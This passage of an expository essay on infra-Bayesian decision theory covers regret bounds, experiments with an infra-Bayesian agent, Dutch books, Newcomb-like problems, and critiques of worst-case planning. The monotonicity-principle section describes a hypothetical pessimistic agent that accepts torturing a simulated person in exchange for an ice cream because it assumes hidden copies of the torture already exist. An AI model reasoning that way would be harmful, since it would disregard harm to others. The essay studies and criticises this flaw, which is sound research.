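Kosoy thought the distinction between internal and external results was less sharp than this. If the original problem is to create a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and infra-Bayesianism is part of that theory, then its theorems are already partly external. Results about infra-bandits are toy models, but they may be steps towards much stronger ones. A regret bound could conceivably be so powerful that satisfying it would be good evidence that an algorithm is a general intelligence, and it would be odd to call that result internal. This is a fair point about where the research might lead, but it doesn't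 show how far the research has got, which is what Wentworth, as an outsider, wanted to know.

### Results since 2023

In 2023, Matolcsi could cite theorems that regret goes to zero, but no published rates for how fast. Kosoy's 2024 thesis gives rates for laws that consist of linear equations about the average outcome. In one example, a doctor prescribes doses every month to a patient with three possible symptoms. The doctor knows how two of them depend on the treatment, apart from a few numbers that vary between patients, and treats the third as Murphy's choice. Total regret grows roughly as √N over N months, so halving the average regret takes about four times as long. If the best action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin, total regret can grow only logarithmically. Regret is often much worse in simple problems where each law is instead an inequality about the expected reward.

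Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider arbitrary classes of laws about repeated decisions and define a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while learning little about which laws are true. Roughly, if the coefficient shrinks like a power of the permitted estimation error, and the laws can be estimated well enough, then regret grows like T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves this. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the error, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

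They also treat tasks that have states and restart after every episode. For S states, A actions and episodes of length H, they prove a regret bound of about H√(S³AT) after T episodes, where the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Halving the bound on average regret now takes four times as many episodes instead of eight. For the linear laws of the thesis, they reduce the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear.

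They estimate laws with a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 paper. The market draws partly on Garrabrant induction, in which traders bet on mathematical statements. Each law has a bettor, and the odds can't keep contradicting a true law, because its bettor would then profit without limit. A separate, pessimistic bettor is needed for predictions that are consistent with a true law but too high. Suppose a true law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an action, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The pessimistic bettor bets that the reward will be lower than predicted.

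The bound on the market's error relative to the true laws grows only with the logarithm of the number of laws, so multiplying that number by a thousand adds about 7 to the bound. This bears on Matolcsi's complaint about detail, because a large stock of laws need not require much more data to estimate, although it may make good decisions harder to find. The obvious obstacle is computation, which Appel and Kosoy leave aside. Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 algorithm runs in polynomial time for one family of linear laws, and their hardness results show how little that family can be widened. Merging states, as Gelb describes, gives simpler laws, but each merger weakens the guarantee by giving Murphy more freedom.

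Matolcsi's 2023 verdict is partly out of date, because some of this work is external by his own test. Other researchers had already studied how to learn an unknown zero-sum game from repeated play, and the logarithmic bound in the thesis and the bound for episodic tasks both improve on earlier results on that problem.

The hot stove remains a problem because all these bounds compare the agent with what it could secure against Murphy. A stricter kind of regret compares it with the best fixed action in hindsight. By that standard b is a mistake, since a would have led to 0.1 less loss every time. Algorithms for adversarial bandits keep this regret low when there are finitely many actions and no lasting states, so in such problems an agent can be guaranteed not to keep touching the stove. Appel and Kosoy don't require low hindsight regret in general because, for some laws with states, it must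 grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

There is now also a working agent, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built for small problems without states and describe in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one experiment, the first of two actions pays off with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. The probabilities may change on every turn. The agent always chooses the second action, which guarantees at least 40%, however well the first one does. If the true probabilities were 70% and 40%, it would lose 0.3 per turn forever compared with the best choice. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could be making the first action look attractive, but they acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

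In a second experiment, which involves some learning, one action earns a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the first also has a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian with the correct prior. A Bayesian who thought only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian who knew this. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is.

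Aryal and colleagues also test the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $10 at stake in the opaque box and $1 in the other. The agent follows the best policy, taking only the opaque box when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But it knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment doesn't test the learning that Matolcsi found interesting.

### Whether real systems resemble the ideal

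Matolcsi's critical review of February 2023 raises a doubt that better bounds would not remove. It compares Kosoy's research programme to the study of perfect play in chess. The minimax algorithm, which searches every line of play to the end, is far too slow to run, but it provably won't lose to a beginner's checkmate. Garry Kasparov and the chess program AlphaZero approximate minimax play, so we can expect the same of them. Similarly, we might learn something about powerful AI systems from a theory of an ideal agent.

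Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous systems will be close enough to the ideal. He imagines them as roughly as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, and able to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but knowing how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would not have helped British generals predict his movements. As Matolcsi understands the plan, Kosoy hopes that people will build advanced AI on principles they understand, or will understand deep learning well enough to see what it approximates. Matolcsi expects opaque training methods to produce transformative AI first.

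The comparison with Napoleon is a stronger objection to predictions of how a system will think than to performance guarantees. The quarter-of-the-bits theorem holds for any policy with low regret, including one that a neural network happened to learn, and doesn't require the system to reason about Murphy. But to apply the theorem to a network, someone would first have to show that the network has low regret under every law in a useful class. Existing proofs show this only for algorithms designed for the purpose.

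## Whether an agent should plan for the worst case

Matolcsi accepts that an infra-Bayesian agent can use less detailed hypotheses than a Bayesian one, but he thinks the infra-Bayesian agent is needlessly paranoid. A reader of his post went further and argued that a Bayesian agent should do better when nobody is working against it, so training in ordinary conditions should produce Bayesian agents.

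Kosoy had already answered a similar complaint from a reader of the original series. The reader wrote that in the worst case a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody chooses plans by how well they handle that. Kosoy replied that the agent still has a prior over laws. Some law puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this law will plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst "only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable".

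If the prior gives weights w₁, w₂, … to laws Θ₁, Θ₂, …, the agent picks the policy π that minimizes

w₁L(π, Θ₁, γ) + w₂L(π, Θ₂, γ) + …

Murphy does his worst within each law, but the agent averages over the laws. A law that lets Murphy do anything adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. In Appel's example, an agent is playing slot machines when a meteor might strike. If it assigns 95% probability to a law under which the machines behave normally and 5% to one under which anything can happen, it plays the machines. But if a single law allows both a meteor and no meteor, Murphy always sends the meteor, and the agent spends its time on tearful goodbyes. How paranoid the agent is depends on which uncertainties its prior assigns probabilities to and which its laws leave to Murphy.

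Some hostile laws do affect the choice. Another reader worried that the agent would destroy resources to keep them from Murphy, and Appel worked through a case in which the harm Murphy can do grows with the available energy. Suppose acting normally brings no loss in a normal world and a loss of 1 in the hostile one, while burning the energy brings a loss of 0.7 in both. An agent that gives the normal world probability p expects a loss of 1 − p from acting normally, so it burns the energy only if p is below 30%.

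Someone summarizing the series for the Alignment Newsletter asked why the agent should plan for the worst case when other rules might work as well. Kosoy answered that only the worst case gives a guarantee in every world that obeys a law the agent can learn. Planning for an average case requires a probability distribution over whole worlds, which brings back the false assumption that the world is simple enough for the agent to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent only has to assume that the world has some simple, easily computed properties it can exploit.

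This resolves the stroke example, but it helps less with regularities that the agent's laws can't express, because what counts as "unknowable" depends on the hypothesis class. The hot stove problem arises from good luck that no law in the class explains.

### Dutch books

A reading group that had discussed Matolcsi's post asked him whether anyone could get an infra-Bayesian agent to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Philosophers have long used Dutch books to argue that beliefs must obey the rules of probability. As *The Material Theory of Induction* describes the argument, an agent reveals its beliefs by the bets it accepts and refuses, and if those beliefs break the rules, some combination of bets it accepts will guarantee a loss.

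Matolcsi was fairly sure that a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit against an infra-Bayesian agent, because the agent can refuse both sides of a bet. For the urn with between 40% and 60% red balls, the agent will pay up to $40 for a bet that pays $100 on red, and will sell the same bet for $60 or more. At prices in between, it does neither. A bookmaker could guarantee a profit by selling the agent a bet on red and a bet on black for more than $100 together, but the agent will pay at most $80 for the pair. Buying the pair for less than $100 would also guarantee a profit, but the agent charges at least $120.

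The same reasoning covers any collection of bets the agent accepts one at a time. The agent accepts a bet only if its expected gain is at least zero under every distribution in the credal set. The combined expected gain of several such bets is then also at least zero, which rules out a guaranteed loss.

An agent that plans for the worst case can lose money for certain on bets spread over time if it updates each distribution in its set separately. Suppose it pays $49 for a ticket worth $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Someone then tosses a second coin, of completely unknown bias, and announces only whether the two coins match. Given either announcement, the probability that the first coin landed heads depends on the second coin's bias, so that probability could now be anything from 0 to 1. The agent would then value the ticket at zero and sell it for $1, losing $48 however the coins landed.

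An infra-Bayesian agent chooses its whole policy in advance. It keeps the ticket because doing so has an expected gain of $1 whatever the second coin's bias. Kosoy and Appel's update rule preserves such plans. For each distribution, the rule records how probable the announcement was and what the agent would have gained if the announcement had been different. Kosoy notes that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had published the correct rule in 1993.

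The reading group also asked whether every sufficiently smart agent would be infra-Bayesian. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy guesses yes. Matolcsi doubts it, and also doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be close to any ideal agent. He suspects that only the basic Bayesian insight, that agents update on evidence, will help anyone understand how an AI thinks. Infra-Bayesian agents' safety from Dutch books removes one argument that capable agents must be Bayesian, but it doesn't show that they must be infra-Bayesian, because an agent could refuse the same bets without planning for the worst case in everything else.

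### Newcomb's problem

Murphy's knowledge of the agent's policy becomes useful when the world contains a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, box A visibly contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor called Omega has put $1 million in B if it expects the agent to take only B, and nothing otherwise. An agent following causal decision theory considers only the effects of its action, so it takes both boxes, since the money is already in place. Under evidential decision theory, the agent takes only B because it treats its action as evidence about what B contains.

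An ordinary environment responds to the agent's actions but has no access to its policy, so it can't contain Omega. Matolcsi makes Murphy behave exactly like Omega by adding a law to the hypothesis class: if the agent takes only B and finds it empty, all its losses are wiped out forever. When the agent's policy is to take only B, Murphy fills it, because leaving it empty would wipe out all the losses he has inflicted. When the policy is to take both boxes, the law doesn't restrict him, and he leaves B empty.

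The agent doesn't know at first whether it lives under such a law, so it sometimes takes only B to test this. If the contents of B don't depend on its choice, it sometimes finds B empty and its losses continue, which contradicts the law. It then learns to take both boxes, apart from rare experiments. Against Omega, it finds the money every time it takes only B, so it settles on taking only B. Matolcsi likes this part of the theory because nobody is born knowing how the game works, and an agent should learn the right choice by playing or by watching others play.

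He is less happy with the law itself, which he calls "kind of hacky". An earlier version looked more contrived still. Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) uses $1 and $100 as the prizes and gives the agent infinite utility whenever Omega is wrong, a device known as the Nirvana trick:

| Agent's policy | Omega expects one box | Omega expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $100 | infinite |
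| Take both boxes | infinite | $1 |

Murphy picks the worst entry in each row, so the agent compares $100 with $1 and takes one box. A reader objected that this was just evidential decision theory with zero probability on wrong predictions. Larsen agreed that the two give the same answer here, but said they differ in counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an evidential agent refuses because paying would only lose it $100. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because it evaluates the whole policy, and a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average.

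Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) replaces the special reward with a change to the probabilities. The weights in a distribution may add up to less than 1, and the missing weight is the probability of a logical contradiction. A history in which the agent acts against Omega's prediction gets zero weight, so it adds nothing to the expected loss. Murphy wants the loss to be high, so he avoids contradictions. He has the same incentive under Matolcsi's law, but here it comes from how the theory represents an impossible event. Appel has similarly written that the trick began as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now follows from the mathematics.

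Gelb also works through a blackmail problem that evidential decision theory gets wrong. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. An evidential agent pays because it treats paying as evidence that there are no termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses. An owner with a policy of paying gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $10,990 on average, while an owner who refuses loses $10,000 on average.

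Planning for the worst case fails on one version of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills B only if it expects the agent to take B alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only B when it is full, which earns the million. Murphy, however, can choose the prediction that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B full. B is then empty, so the agent never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Whatever its policy, the agent can do no better than take both boxes and collect $1,000.

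This problem violates a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, the condition requires a worse policy to differ from the best one in at least one situation that arises under the worse policy. Gelb states a theorem that when a problem meets this condition, policies that are optimal against Murphy as γ goes to 1 are also optimal for the original problem.

A little noise fixes the transparent case. Suppose Omega has a 1% chance of filling B even when it expects the agent to take both boxes. Over 500 rounds, the chance that B is never full is below 1%. When the agent sees a full box and takes only that one, it contradicts the prediction, and the whole history drops out of the expected loss. Murphy therefore does better over many rounds if he predicts correctly. In a single round, the false prediction reduces the expected loss by only 1%, so he still chooses it. Infinite utility would deter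 him even in a single round, because any chance of it outweighs everything else. Gelb's version is less contrived, but it needs repeated rounds to work in this problem.

None of this is evidence for pessimism itself. Kosoy agreed with the newsletter's author that an agent that planned for the best case would also take one box if a wrong prediction carried an infinite penalty. Either agent solves Newcomb's problem because it imagines a chooser who knows its policy and has a reason to predict it correctly.

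### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi's main argument against worst-case planning is that it can make an agent indifferent to causing harm. He starts from the moral assumption that the badness of n identical tortures grows more slowly than n, perhaps like the square root of n, or not at all after the first. If one computer runs a perfect simulation of a person being tortured, running the same simulation on a second computer doesn't seem twice as bad. A single computer might check every step by doing it twice, and this hardly doubles the harm.

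Suppose someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent has never observed the insides of quarks, so it assumes they are as bad as possible, packed with copies of every conceivable torment, including this one. If there are already a trillion copies and total badness grows with the square root of their number, one more adds about half a millionth of what the first would have added. With enough copies, the addition is negligible. Because the ice cream is good, the agent assumes there are no hidden copies of it and counts it in full, so it accepts the deal. In general, the agent acts as if no event had negative value, which is the monotonicity principle.

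The argument fails without the assumption about copies, because the new torture is then as bad as the first. But that assumption alone doesn't favour ice cream over torture. As Matolcsi points out, a Bayesian in a vast universe has no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, and would still refuse. The asymmetry arises because Murphy can fill unobserved places with whatever he likes.

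A commenter suggested that an agent that assumes the worst would do horrible things, since they would still be an improvement on what it assumed. Matolcsi disagreed, arguing that the agent soon sees that the chair in the room isn't broken, infers that some law protects it, and has no reason to break it.

Matolcsi presents the principle as a consequence of infra-Bayesianism under reasonable extra assumptions. Kosoy replied that it follows only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty that allows anything to be simulated somewhere. The weighted sum over laws supports Kosoy. Suppose the ice cream is worth 1 and the first instance of torture is worth −1,000. The agent puts 99% of its prior on a law that lets Murphy decide what is inside quarks and 1% on a law that says they are empty. Accepting the deal gains 1 under the first law and loses 999 under the second, an average of −9, so the agent refuses.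 The argument works only if nearly all the prior's weight is on laws that let Murphy decide what is in such places. Still, no observation could tell these two laws apart, so the agent's behavior would always depend on its prior.

The agent must also care about things it will never observe. The agents in Matolcsi's introductory post don't, because their losses depend only on their own actions and observations. The principle is notorious in connection with infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension about agents that care about what they will never observe.

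### Which computations are running

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe agents whose hypotheses concern both the physical world and the results of computations. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the main motivation. An agent that models the world through its own camera has a simple way to describe the hypothesis that a constant of physics will double if every pixel turns the same colour. A physicalist agent gives this hypothesis very little weight, because "every pixel of this camera" is extremely complicated to describe in terms of fundamental physics.

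The theory needs a definition of what it means for the universe to run a computation. The definition can be pictured with a collection of answer sheets, each giving a result for every computation of interest, and many of them wrong. A history of the physical world is compatible with some of these sheets. If all the compatible sheets give 63 for 7 × 9, the world has computed 7 × 9 somewhere. If they give different answers, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out or laid 63 objects in seven rows of nine. A person's experience counts as a computation in the same sense, and the agent's loss depends on which computations are running.

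The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that turns beliefs about physics into beliefs about which computations are running. In the original version, whenever a set of compatible sheets was possible, so was any smaller set that still contained the correct sheet. The sheets in a smaller set agree on more, which means more computations are running. Murphy could therefore always suppose that a harmful computation was already running, so the agent had no reason to avoid starting it.

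Kosoy acknowledged that the principle was a serious problem, but sometimes considered accepting it because an AI that obeyed it might still create little suffering, since suffering would use resources that could produce happiness. Matolcsi strongly opposes this reasoning. Kosoy also said that the assumption behind the principle gave hypotheses natural mathematical properties when the agent refined its picture of the world. These properties might matter for learning, though nobody knew whether they were necessary.

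Ogren removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The transform starts from the possibilities with the largest sets of compatible sheets and adds only what is needed to make a valid hypothesis. A hypothesis can now specify that a program isn't running, so starting the program can make things worse. The old theory could describe a selfish agent with several copies only if the agent cared about its best-off copy, but the new theory allows many other preferences.

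In exchange, the theory loses a natural property of the old transform, which is that narrowing a hypothesis only removes possibilities. With the conservative transform, narrowing can also add them. Ogren's example has one physical state and two answer sheets. An agent that knows nothing about which sheet is correct concludes that both are compatible with the world, so nothing is computing the answer. In Ogren's words, it "confidently states that there is absolutely no connection between computations and physics". If the agent then narrows its beliefs to the first sheet, it concludes that something is computing the answer, which it had ruled out when it knew nothing. The lost property looks close to the behaviour under refinement that Kosoy had wanted to keep.

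The construction supports Kosoy's reply to Matolcsi, since the agent still plans for the worst case without the monotonicity principle. But the argument can still apply to such an agent if its physical beliefs leave open whether quarks contain torture simulations, because Murphy can then choose a world in which they do. There is also no learning theory for physicalist agents yet. Ogren calls this the biggest remaining hole, because nobody has defined a form of regret that such agents can reduce by learning, let alone proved bounds on it.

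### Worlds worse than random ones

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Matolcsi's argument, has different reasons for favoring planning for the worst case and a different worry about it. Most everyday situations are already highly optimized, so random changes usually make them worse. An agent that searches for the best plan also tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Both facts justify some pessimism about whatever the agent doesn't understand.

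But random changes make things worse only if the current state is better than a random one. On a test with five choices per question, guessing scores 20% on average, so anyone scoring below that would do better by guessing. Meteorites would improve a minefield by setting off some of the mines. If a hostile optimizer had arranged a world to maximize human suffering, sabotage would probably help, but Dearnaley thinks an infra-Bayesian agent would expect it to make things worse. He considers it extremely dangerous to give a powerful AI a decision theory that leads it to the wrong intuitions about such worlds.

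Dearnaley's remedy, which he calls Meso-Bayesianism, sets the value of a completely randomized world at zero and has Murphy push everything towards zero. Murphy would then work against anyone trying to build a hell. Dearnaley says he isn't enough of a mathematician to know what this would do to the proofs. The theory would probably lose its central guarantee, because if Murphy stops at zero, the agent has no limit on how much worse than zero things could get. The original theory can handle the minefield if the agent has learned a law about what meteorites do to mines. Dearnaley's objection applies when the agent has no such law, but then it has no reason to expect sabotage to help.
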